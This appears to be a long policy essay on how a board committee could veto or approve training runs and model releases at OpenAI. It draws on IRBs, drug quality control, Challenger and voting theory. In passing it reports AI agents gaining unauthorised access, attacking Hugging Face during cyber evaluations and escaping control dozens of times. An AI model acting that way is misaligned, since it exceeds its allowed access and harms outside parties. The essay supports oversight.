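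Under the stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November, staff may review their determinations with the Safety Advisory Group, and the SSC oversees them. This brings the SSC closer to decisions made before release, but it still allows an executive to move a model into internal use without the committee's consent.

Outsiders will also see some of this work, under agreements with four organisations that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November. One, METR, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The blog thezvi welcomed the agreements but noted that assessors will have much less access than employees and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The findings could help a committee judge a model, but would be less useful for checking whether managers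 had followed its instructions.

California sued OpenAI on the same day. The state is seeking a court order requiring safe testing and development, and payment for past violations, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the business as defendants. The allegations are unproven, but the lawsuit gives the nonprofit's directors their own legal reason to care about what happens before release.

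### The case for early and late vetoes

The simplest argument for an early veto is that harm can come before release, as the July incident showed. Refusing also becomes more expensive as a project advances. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and will bring in $10 billion. Refusing before training costs the company $9 billion, which is the lost revenue minus the training bill it avoids. Once the company has paid for training, refusing costs the full $10 billion, and the company may also have promised the model to customers. Executives may press for release even harder than these figures justify, because people often continue a project to avoid admitting that they wasted money on it.

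The main argument for waiting until after training is that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose one large run in 20 produces a model too dangerous to release. A committee deciding before training, with no other information, would have to refuse 19 harmless runs to prevent the dangerous one. If it waits for tests that flag 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, about 30 per cent of the flagged models will be dangerous. Refusing every flagged model would block between two and three safe models for each dangerous one, compared with 19 before training, but it would miss a fifth of the dangerous models.

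These numbers are invented, and real tests are harder to interpret. Still, they show why an early veto would work badly if the committee had to predict whether the finished model would be safe to sell. Before training, directors can more usefully ask whether the company could contain a dangerous model. For example, they can check that one security failure won't give a model access to the internet, that monitors will run on every test, and that staff can stop a run quickly. They can ask engineers to demonstrate these safeguards on an existing model. After the reported failure of a kill switch in September, they would have good reason to insist on a demonstration.

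As training continues, the committee can ask about the model itself, since tests of checkpoints may show new abilities before anyone decides to scale up. In its November essay, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing successive capability thresholds. It favoured basing these on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations, as Free Press Journal reported. Staff can measure perplexity throughout a run, so a committee could use it as an early numerical trigger. But perplexity doesn't measure whether the model will deceive its testers or exploit a flaw in its environment. OpenAI intended the thresholds as standards for the whole industry and did not propose giving a board committee power over them.

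A committee that has to approve hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them carefully. Robinson thinks OpenAI already moves too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care, and he blames its culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, adding a veto at every stage could produce more documents without much more thought.

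Routine review can work. The risk managers in Berg's study reviewed mortgages every day as their job, and requiring their agreement cut defaults sharply. Daily decisions at an AI developer are therefore better suited to full-time staff than to a board committee.

### Letting staff apply the committee's conditions

A committee can cover many decisions without making them all itself if it sets conditions, officers apply them, and anyone who wants an exception has to ask the committee. Banks handle trading limits in much the same way. METR found that companies' safety frameworks commonly describe when they will test models and when they will halt development. Those descriptions are the beginnings of such conditions, but the frameworks still need a rule that only the committee can relax the conditions.

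Safety cases could determine when a decision needs approval. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) ties each safety case to "a given operational context". A case for training a model without internet access therefore doesn't cover giving it to employees who will connect it to the company's code. Researchers would need a new case whenever they wanted to use a model in a context the approved case didn't cover. An officer could approve the new case if it met the committee's conditions; otherwise, the committee would have to decide.

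For OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026, the conditions might have required monitors to run on every evaluation involving tools, and work to stop if a model gained unauthorised access. The monitors were not running, so the cyber evaluations would have needed the committee's consent to begin. Work would also have stopped once staff recognised the unauthorised access, and only the committee could have let it resume. If staff had followed these rules, directors would have had two chances to intervene before the attack.

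Stopping work has to be easier than restarting it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A committee could not meet that quickly, and making staff wait for one would be dangerous. Staff should be free to stop work on their own authority and should need the committee's consent only to restart after a serious failure. Restarting can usually wait a day or two while directors ask questions.

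The committee would also have to define "serious". The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If every minor case went to the directors, they would go back to approving requests routinely. One solution is for the committee to handle every case in which a model reaches an outside system, obtains credentials it shouldn't have, or disables monitoring. Officers could handle the rest and regularly send the committee a list of them.

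Three decisions are too important for the committee to delegate: whether to publish the weights of a highly capable model, whether to release or internally deploy the first model to reach a new threshold, and whether to change the framework. Control over the framework matters most, because executives who can rewrite it can remove the conditions that everyone else must apply. Officers can decide on individual training runs and tool access within those conditions.

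Delegation gives officers considerable authority because they decide whether a case fits the conditions. Under pressure from executives, officers may interpret the conditions generously or let a team relabel a decision so that it needs no exception. The committee can discourage this by checking a random sample of their decisions. If officers wrongly approve 5 per cent of a large number of requests, a random sample of 40 has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. The reviewers would need enough expertise to recognise a mistake, and they could not work for the executives whose projects they were checking.

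## Requiring approval compared with allowing a veto

When a decision reaches the committee, a blocking veto lets the company go ahead unless the committee objects, while affirmative approval makes the company wait until the committee approves. If all the members attend, understand the evidence and vote, and a simple majority decides, the two rules usually produce the same result. The results differ when the committee is silent, split, uninformed or out of time.

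If a company plans to release a model on Friday and the committee can't meet until Monday, a blocking veto allows the release, while an approval rule holds it until the committee approves it. The outcomes are the same if a four-member committee meets in time but splits two to two, because neither side has a majority. Members who can't follow the test results may feel they have no grounds to object, but they can reasonably withhold approval until someone explains the results. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General gives its committee an "effective approval right" but doesn't settle what happens in these cases.

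### What happens when the committee is silent

Suppose the committee reaches a view before launch in 80 per cent of cases. When it does, it catches 90 per cent of unsafe models and never stops a safe one. A blocking veto stops 72 per cent of unsafe models (0.8 × 0.9). An approval rule stops the same 72 per cent and also holds back the 20 per cent on which the committee hasn't reached a view, for a total of 92 per cent. But it also delays 20 per cent of safe models.

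If the committee eventually reviews the delayed models just as accurately, it will wrongly approve the release of a tenth of the unsafe ones, so requiring approval permanently stops 90 per cent of unsafe models.

Whether requiring approval is worth the delay depends on how common unsafe models are and how much damage they do. If one model in 20 is unsafe, the approval rule delays 19 safe models for every unsafe one it holds back. Requiring approval then costs less than allowing a veto if an unsafe release does more than about 21 times as much damage as a delay costs (19 ÷ 0.9). If a delay costs $100 million, the break-even point is about $2.1 billion of damage. If only one model in 1,000 were unsafe, the break-even point would be about $111 billion, still below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Approval therefore makes sense for a model that may be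 near one of OpenAI's thresholds. A blocking veto may be enough for a small update that could do little damage.

Executives can also influence how often the committee reaches a view by sending documents late. If the committee reaches a view in only half of cases, a blocking veto stops 45 per cent of unsafe models. Under an approval rule, the same lateness would delay half of all releases, so executives who want to launch have a reason to send the documents early. They still have no reason to include a test result that makes the model look bad. An approval rule encourages them to supply enough information to win approval, which may be less than the committee needs.

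US law on new chemicals has used both approval and veto rules. Under a 1976 law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, and could begin production if the agency took no action within 90 days, according to Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*. Companies had to submit any test data they had but did not have to produce any. Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, told Congress that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety data. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had no incentive to do them. The EPA could restrict a chemical because the information was insufficient, but it did not often use its authority to obtain more. The Government Accountability Office had found in 1994 that the EPA completed its reviews on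 time.

Since 2016, a company has had to wait for the EPA to make an affirmative determination about a new chemical's safety. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reported that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically met the 90-day limit for these determinations less than 10 per cent of the time. Of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 16 had experienced delays, and some said that delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. AI developers could face the same problem if an older model with weaker safeguards stayed in use while a safer one waited for approval.

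The chemicals record provides clearer evidence that requiring approval delays decisions than that it prevents harm. The 2016 law also gave the EPA more work on each chemical, so requiring approval may not explain all of the delay. A late decision also does not mean that the agency kept a harmful chemical off the market. Congress had made a similar change for medicines much earlier. Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the regulator intervened, according to the FDA. Amendments in 1962 required "affirmative approval", as the Supreme Court of the United States (1973) described it.

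### Who has to prove what

The rule for what happens when the committee says nothing also affects the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a blocking veto, a member who wants to stop a release has to persuade colleagues that something is wrong with it, whereas under an approval rule the executives have to persuade the committee that the release is safe enough. But people can reverse the burden during a meeting without changing the written rule, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

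Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had something close to a right of approval over the launch of Challenger. NASA required its contractors to certify in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready to fly. The evening before the launch, Thiokol engineers recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, because cold might stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard that George Hardy, a NASA official, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

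NASA staff challenged the engineers' reasoning, and someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concerns, but he didn't have the data. Thiokol's managers then discussed the matter privately, overruled the engineers and recommended the launch. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, had opposed the launch at first but changed his mind. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he testified, adding that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready before. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

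Thiokol's engineers could not have proved that every seal would fail, and the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out at the hearing that five of the seals did not. Directors can't prove that an AI model will cause a disaster either. A company that adopts an approval rule should therefore specify what executives must show, such as a safety case for the planned use, and let committee members vote no simply because that evidence is missing.

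### How many objections should stop a release

The committee also needs a voting threshold. Suppose each of five members independently objects to an unsafe model with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. If three objections are needed to stop a model, the committee has about an 84 per cent chance of stopping an unsafe one and about a 1 per cent chance of stopping a safe one. The first figure is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five members object (0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168), and the second is calculated the same way.

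If one objection is enough to block a model, the committee stops 99.8 per cent of unsafe models (1 − 0.3⁵) and 41 per cent of safe ones (1 − 0.9⁵). If two objections are needed, it stops 97 per cent of unsafe models and 8 per cent of safe ones. The right-hand columns of the table are based on the assumption that in half of cases all five members follow the same briefing, so either all of them object or none do, with the same probabilities as for a single member.

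| Objections needed | Unsafe models stopped, independent votes | Safe models stopped, independent votes | Unsafe models stopped, shared briefing in half of cases | Safe models stopped, shared briefing in half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 84% | 1% | 77% | 5% |
| Two | 97% | 8% | 83% | 9% |
| One | 99.8% | 41% | 85% | 25% |

If one model in 20 is unsafe and members vote independently, lowering the threshold from three objections to two stops about ten more safe models for each extra unsafe one it stops. Lowering it to one stops about 220 more safe models for each extra unsafe one. Two objections would therefore be a reasonable threshold if an unsafe release is much more harmful than a mistaken refusal. Giving every member a veto is much harder to justify, unless a single objection only delays the release until the full committee can discuss it.

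Absences weaken a blocking veto but make an approval rule stricter. Suppose two of the five members miss the meeting. If a blocking veto still needs three objections, all three members present must object, and the committee stops only 34 per cent of unsafe models. If an approval rule still needs three votes in favour, all three must approve, so the committee holds back 97 per cent of unsafe models and 27 per cent of safe ones. A company could therefore weaken a blocking veto by scheduling meetings when some members can't attend.

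Committee members are unlikely to judge independently, because they read the same documents and listen to each other. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation, common sources of information and strategic voting as reasons votes become correlated. The shared briefing in the table simplifies a standard model, described in *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), in which an opinion leader influences how individuals vote. If the members always followed the briefing, the committee would stop the same share of models as a single member would, 70 per cent of unsafe ones and 10 per cent of safe ones, whatever the threshold.

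Adding members wouldn't solve this. In the shared-briefing example, every member follows the briefing in half of cases, and the briefing is wrong about 30 per cent of unsafe models, so even a committee of thousands would miss 15 per cent of them. Correlation makes unanimous mistakes far more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70 per cent of the time. If they judged independently, all 14 would be wrong in about one case in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong in about one case in 67.

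In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured correlated errors in AI models that a company might use as reviewers. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject items with known right answers, such as computer programs and solutions to mathematical problems. Errors by models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, and a single model asked repeatedly made nearly the same errors each time. Li and Hai then assigned a loss to each kind of mistake and compared committees by their average loss. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the voting threshold to suit the assigned losses reduced the average to 52.50, and also allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.77.

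In these tests, setting the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake would be mattered more than modelling the correlation. Directors may differ from language models, but a company can compare the seriousness of mistakes more easily than it can measure how alike its directors think. It can also make their judgments more independent by having members write down their views before discussing a release, and by giving at least one of them evidence that didn't come through the executives. Li and Hai showed that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when members' errors are more closely correlated for bad proposals than for good ones. This could happen if all the members relied on the same flawed test.

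### Approval inside a drug company

Drug manufacturers already give some of their own staff a right of approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires each US manufacturer to have a unit with authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels, finished drugs and procedures that affect a drug's quality. Under *Production record review*, in the same code, a batch can't leave until the unit has reviewed and approved its production records, so a missing signature has the same effect as a refusal.

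Shipping without the signature is illegal even if the drug turns out to be harmless, because US law treats a drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules as "adulterated". If a sales manager overrode the unit and shipped a batch, the government could seize it, seek a court order to stop further shipments, or prosecute the company and the executives responsible. Those executives can be guilty of a lesser offence even if they did not intend the breach.

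In the European Union, a named individual, the Qualified Person, certifies each batch of a medicine in a register before its release. GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person* explains that this person ensures each batch complies with the law, the drug's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice. If a company releases batches without certification, national regulators can suspend or revoke its manufacturing licence. They can also suspend a Qualified Person facing proceedings for neglecting these duties.

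These arrangements show that employees of a profit-making company can hold an effective right of approval. The US rule on quality control units doesn't protect their members from dismissal, but a company that dismisses them still can't legally ship an unapproved batch. An AI company could also require a signature, but without a similar law it would mostly have to enforce the requirement itself.

Approving a batch is also easier than approving a new AI model. Regulators have already decided that the drug is safe and effective enough to sell, so the quality staff check that the company made the batch correctly. Releasing a new model is more like approving a new drug. Quality control units are therefore a better precedent for officers applying a committee's conditions than for directors deciding whether to release the first model to reach a new capability threshold.

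### Directors as managers

A common worry about approval rules is that they turn directors into managers. If directors must agree to each important release, they may spend their time on launch plans instead of overseeing the people who make them. They also become easier to blame, because a director who voted for a release that caused a disaster is more obviously responsible than one who never objected. Fear of blame could make directors refuse safe models or, after problems appeared, defend a model they had approved.

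An approval rule could also lead staff to rely on the committee to catch problems, as managers at some banks may have relied on risk officers. Schuett and colleagues suggest reducing this danger by making clear what an ethics board will and won't examine.

The worry is a good reason to limit approval to a few decisions, but it doesn't rule approval out. Directors already approve mergers without running the acquired companies, and they can decide whether the evidence for a release is good enough without telling engineers how to train the model. The European rules for medicines offer a useful way to divide the work. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, a Qualified Person must carry out some duties personally but can delegate others and rely on the company's quality systems, with "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". A blocking veto doesn't remove the risk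 of blame either, because people may ask why directors who saw a worrying report did nothing.

Directors can give conditional approval instead of a simple yes or no. For example, they could allow a release to 50 selected customers for 90 days, with monitoring, and require another vote before the company expanded access. Similarly, the EPA can issue an order that the manufacturer of a new chemical must follow.

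The Challenger accident illustrates why only the committee should be able to waive the conditions of its approval. A NASA project manager placed a constraint on launches because of damage to the seals, then waived it for six consecutive flights. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. A committee's approval should also lapse if the company breaks the conditions.

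Deadlines can keep an approval rule from causing open-ended delay. The company could give the committee 14 days to decide, starting only when it receives a complete safety case, and treat a missed deadline as a refusal. Executives would then know by a fixed date whether they could go ahead and, if refused, could revise the proposal or take their complaint to the full board. The committee might still use silence to avoid a difficult decision, so its chair should have to explain every missed deadline to the board in writing.

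Security fixes need an exception because waiting two weeks for approval would increase the harm if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a released model. Staff should be free to restrict the model, withdraw it or return to an approved version at any time. They should also be able to install an urgent fix without prior approval, provided it adds no new capabilities and they notify the committee within a day. If the committee hasn't approved the fix within a week, the company should switch off the affected feature rather than remove the fix, which would expose the flaw again.

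## Ethics review boards as a model for reviewing training runs

US law already gives one kind of committee a binding veto over research. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded studies of human subjects, as well as trials of new drugs and medical devices, before they begin. The university or company doing the research cannot overrule a refusal. An AI developer could copy this rule almost word for word, but the rest of the system would be harder to copy because its protections are mostly limited to study participants. After 50 years, the responsible agencies still have not measured how well the system protects those participants.

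### The one-way rule

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a syphilis study of hundreds of African American men, some of whom had the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until an Associated Press article exposed the study in 1972, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Two years later, Congress required institutions that wanted federal health money for research on human subjects to set up review boards. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies adopted shared regulations, known as the Common Rule.

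The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), requires each board to have at least five members (section 46.107). At least one must work mainly in science, at least one mainly outside it, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. The rest can be employees, so a university's board may consist largely of the researchers' colleagues. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but can't help review it.

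Under section 46.111, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the knowledge the study may produce. It also checks that the selection of subjects is fair and that subjects will give informed consent. The study cannot begin until a majority of the members present approve it at a meeting that most members attend. If the board refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond.

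Section 46.112 makes the board's refusal final within the institution. Officials such as a university president may review an approved study again and stop it, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by institution* applies the same rule to research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

An AI company's version might read: "Executives may refuse a training run or release that the committee has approved, but may not proceed with one that it has not." Under this rule, executives could override the committee's approval but not its refusal, and a run or release could not proceed if the committee made no decision.

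Under Section 46.113, the board can suspend or end its approval after a study starts if researchers break the board's conditions, or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. It doesn't have to prove that anyone did something wrong. An AI developer's version of this rule should also cover near misses. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

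### What backs the rule

The veto works largely because the government controls the money. Before research can begin, an institution must certify to the funding agency that an IRB has approved the study. Federal money can't pay for a study that breaks the rules. An agency can also withdraw its support from an institution that seriously fails to comply, and can count the failure against it in later funding applications. The FDA's rules apply to the drug and device research it regulates even if a private company pays.

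An ethics review board's veto binds the institution but not the government. Unless another law forbids it, an agency head can waive the Common Rule for particular research, normally after publishing a notice that explains why.

The Common Rule meets four of the six conditions for a binding veto, with a defined trigger, a clear rule about silence, no override by the institution and a strong remedy. It is weaker on information, because a board works mostly from the researchers' own account, though it can send someone to observe the research and must have a procedure for deciding which projects need checking through other sources. The Common Rule is weakest on removal, because nothing in it stops a university from replacing board members who refuse approval too often.

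Private research that the FDA doesn't regulate can fall entirely outside the ethics review system. Most frontier AI training is also private, and training a model usually isn't a study of human subjects, so a developer's committee would have no federal funder to back its decisions.

### One study, three boards

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested IRBs by inventing a medical device company and sending the same study to three of them. Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The fake device was meant to help women heal after surgery. The investigators had based it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*.

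One board approved the study unanimously after asking for little more than a simpler consent form. It recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". It also accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, although it could have checked this in a public database. The second board asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the proposal, and an employee there later called the proposal "junk". A member of the third board called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged medical licence.

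Coast IRB, a commercial company, approved the fake study and later closed, as Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported. In a statement carried by Applied Clinical Trials' *Congressional sting operation uncovered*, Coast complained that the study was an illegal fraud. The complaint is partly fair, because review boards usually assume that researchers are who they claim to be. But it doesn't excuse Coast for approving the study without the animal results, which the second board had asked for.

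GAO's test shows that competent-looking boards can reach opposite verdicts on the same proposal, which matters if a company can choose its reviewer. It can't show how often IRBs approve bad studies, because GAO chose boards with light paperwork and tested only three. Even if those three had been picked at random, one approval out of three would be consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

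Kutz also described how GAO registered an imaginary IRB with HHS and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a surgical study to approve. HHS had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month, and did not check whether the information in them was true.

### Commercial boards, conflicts and delay

Boards like Coast, which are independent of the institutions doing the research, have become much more important since then. GAO found that in 2021 they made up only 2 per cent of US IRBs but reviewed 48 per cent of the clinical drug research in the FDA's data, up from 25 per cent in 2012. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92 per cent of that research, or 44 per cent of the total. The pandemic may have exaggerated the change, because it disrupted research at universities and hospitals.

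Some experts told GAO that a commercial board might approve studies too readily to please its clients. Others said commercial boards have better-trained staff and can meet several times a week. To limit the conflict of interest, some commercial boards bar members from owning shares in the company and keep business staff out of meetings. University boards have conflicts too, since their institutions want research grants. A 2015 study by Eric Campbell and colleagues, which GAO cites, found that a quarter of academic IRB members with conflicts of interest had voted on a study in which they had a conflict, although the rules forbid it.

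Independent boards are also faster. A RAND Corporation study of 263 government, hospital and university boards found that full review took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university ones. Among the few boards that gave figures to GAO, two independent ones took about three weeks to reach final approval, while two attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. University boards often rely on unpaid faculty members, and some try to improve a study's design as well as check its safety. OpenAI has launched a major model about every three and a half months, so an 18-week review would take longer than the typical gap between its launches.

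Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made a much broader case against IRBs in his 2015 book *The Censor's Hand*, arguing that the system should be abandoned rather than repaired. He argued that IRBs delay, distort and discourage research that could save lives, while doing little for the people they are supposed to protect. He also thought they can't decide well because they lack the expertise, clear rules and accountability that good regulation needs.

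Defenders of ethics boards can reply that delays are easier to see than prevented injuries. Researchers who know that a board will read their plans may remove the dangerous parts before submitting them, as Berg's loan officers may have done with weak mortgage applications. People may also be more willing to volunteer if they trust that someone has checked the study. These arguments are reasonable, but as hard to test as Schneider's claim that the boards do more harm than good.

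GAO found that neither HHS nor the FDA had assessed how well IRBs protect people, partly because no one had a validated way to measure it. GAO recommended that they examine possible ways to measure effectiveness, including sending boards mock studies. HHS met with experts in 2023 and 2024 but, according to GAO, adopted no new measure. GAO nevertheless closed the recommendation as implemented.

Schneider's criticism of vague standards applies directly to AI committees, since capability thresholds also leave much to judgment. His argument about the harm done by delay applies less well. Most studies that IRBs review could injure only a limited number of people, so a board that delays hundreds of useful studies to stop one bad one may well do net harm. A mistaken decision about an AI model could injure far more people, which would justify more delay.

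### What changes when the subject is a model

An IRB shares the decision about risk with the volunteers. If it approves a drug trial, each volunteer still hears about the dangers and can decline. The people an AI model might harm have no such choice. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's cyber evaluations, and OpenAI couldn't have asked for its consent because OpenAI didn't expect to involve anyone outside the company. A committee reviewing a training run would decide for people who can't refuse, so it should demand stronger evidence than an IRB does for a trial with willing volunteers.

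The Common Rule also excludes most of what worries people about AI from IRB review. Under section 46.111(a)(2), IRBs should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks. Suppose researchers recruit volunteers to test whether a model can coach a beginner through a laboratory procedure. The board should weigh the risk that a volunteer spills a dangerous chemical against the importance of the knowledge gained, but it should ignore the possibility that someone will use that knowledge to make a weapon.

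The exclusion has a sensible reason. The regulation's example is effects on public policy, and a board that could consider those might block a study because its members disliked the likely conclusion. An AI committee can't ignore long-range effects, but it could guard against the same abuse by considering only the kinds of severe harm named in the company's safety framework.

IRBs also review a plan that stays mostly fixed. Researchers need the board's approval before they change it, except to remove an immediate hazard to subjects. Staff on a training run couldn't wait weeks for permission each time they changed the tasks, so the committee would have to approve conditions for the run instead of a fixed plan. The Common Rule's yearly review of higher-risk studies would come too late for many training runs, which last only weeks or months.

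Drug trials also limit harm by starting small. The first phase may involve fewer than 100 people, the second fewer than 300 and the third fewer than 3,000, and each gives reviewers evidence about the next. Developers can get similar evidence about a training run from smaller models and early checkpoints. But starting small doesn't limit harm in the same way if the model can escape, because one escaped model could attack thousands of computers, whereas a drug in a first-phase trial can hurt only the people who take it.

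### Monitoring a trial under way

For large or risky trials, sponsors often appoint a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the sponsor. The Common Rule requires adequate monitoring of the data for subjects' safety where appropriate, and these committees are one way to provide it. In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is getting the new drug, but the committee can compare the two groups and recommend stopping if more patients are dying on the drug. The sponsor can reject that recommendation, though it would have trouble explaining any deaths that followed.

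A data monitoring committee therefore has little formal authority but considerable real authority, because it has seen results that the sponsor hasn't. A board committee at an AI company would have the formal authority to stop a training run, but it would know far less than the engineers about what was happening. The company could combine the two kinds of authority by giving a full-time monitoring group live access to test results and incident reports, and having it report to the committee and executives at the same time. The committee would keep the power to stop the run.

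Checking results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5 per cent chance of raising one, the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, each check's chance would have to be about 0.26 per cent. Successive checks on the same trial or model overlap, so the overall chance rises less than this, but trial statisticians still set stricter thresholds in advance for early checks.

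AI developers can tolerate more false alarms than people running medical trials can, because staff can pause a training run and resume it from a checkpoint, whereas ending a trial early may leave a medical question unanswered. Developers should still set thresholds in advance, because executives who choose them after seeing a bad result can find a reason to ignore it.

### Stanford's review of harm to society

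Some AI researchers have tried to fill the gap that the Common Rule leaves. In 2021, organisers of the machine learning conference NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others conditionally, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). Organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. Conference review can keep a paper out, but it happens after the researchers have done the work.

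Stanford University moved the review earlier by tying it to research grants. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review. Applicants to a large AI institute wrote a statement about their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. After the institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two members of a faculty panel read each one and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then either recommended funding or asked for changes, and the institute released the money only after the review was complete.

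The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further work on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. In a survey of researchers with small grants, 58 per cent of the 23 who replied felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Twelve researchers didn't reply, and a few participants had applied partly because of the review, so the survey probably overstates the review's popularity. Bernstein and colleagues also had no record of what the researchers thought beforehand.

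The institute kept the final decision and could have funded a project against the panel's advice, so the review wasn't a binding veto. The lack of refusals doesn't prove that the panel approved projects automatically, since the teams behind 16 projects had to answer its concerns. One team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students.

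Some other promises were weaker. The panel worried that employers or repressive governments might misuse a system for sensing stress at work. The researchers explained how they would protect the data but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. The panel accepted the researchers' promise to discuss the system's privacy features in their papers. An AI committee that wants to stay on good terms with staff could settle for similar promises, so it should ask for conditions it can check, such as a working monitor or a limit on network access.

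The early applicants also tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by requiring specific steps to reduce each risk. A company's risk committee could require the same of executives who want to start a training run.

Stanford's approach could work at a company because it depends on controlling resources rather than on federal law. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to hiring. An AI developer would do better to attach it to computing power. If the people who allocate chips needed the committee's approval to assign them to a large run, a research team could not easily start one by accident or by ignoring an email. A chief executive could still order those people to assign the chips without approval, unless the company's charter or a contract forbade it.

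### Approval before training

Recent proposals for prior approval of training give the decision to a public authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing this requirement in steps. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case covering the model's expected capabilities, the company's information security and its plans for testing. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval, as they would for a rocket launch or some high-risk biological experiments. The run should go ahead only if the regulator could be assured that the risks were low enough.

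The expert board in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would have similar power over a single national project. Both proposals would make a refusal legally binding, but the government would need enough technical staff to judge each run itself.

A law modelled more closely on the Common Rule would leave that judgment to a committee at the company. Before starting any training run above a certain size, the law would require developers to certify to a regulator that a committee with independent members had approved it. The regulator could then concentrate on checking the committees.

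Federal regulators inspect only a small share of the roughly 2,300 institutional review boards (IRBs) they oversee each year. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections aims to make only three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and has calculated that visiting every board once in five years would take more than 300 a year, according to the Government Accountability Office. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so a regulator could inspect all of their risk committees every year and occasionally send them a fictitious training plan to see whether they refused it.

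## Whether a court would enforce a committee's veto

An ethics board's refusal is effective because federal funders back it, but a committee at a private AI company would have to rely on company law. In Delaware, the outcome depends mainly on where the company wrote the veto down. A court would probably enforce a veto in the company's charter, in the terms of its shares or in a contract with a stockholder, but almost certainly not one that the board created by resolution and then voted to ignore. Even a valid veto does little good unless someone entitled to sue brings the case to a judge before the release.

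Suppose a Delaware AI developer has nine directors, three of whom form its risk committee. The company's rules bar it from releasing a new model without the committee's approval. On Monday the committee unanimously refuses to approve a model. On Tuesday the chief executive asks the full board, which votes six to three to release it, and on Wednesday the company does so.

| Where the company wrote the veto | Can the six directors lawfully go ahead? | What it takes to remove the veto |
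|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Yes | A majority vote of the board |
| Bylaws | Usually, once they amend the bylaws | A vote of the stockholders, or of the directors if the charter lets them |
| Certificate of incorporation (the charter) | No | A board resolution and a stockholder vote |
| Contract with a stockholder or nonprofit parent | No, unless the contract contains an exception | The other party's agreement |
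| Special class of shares | No | The consent of whoever holds the shares |

### Resolutions and bylaws

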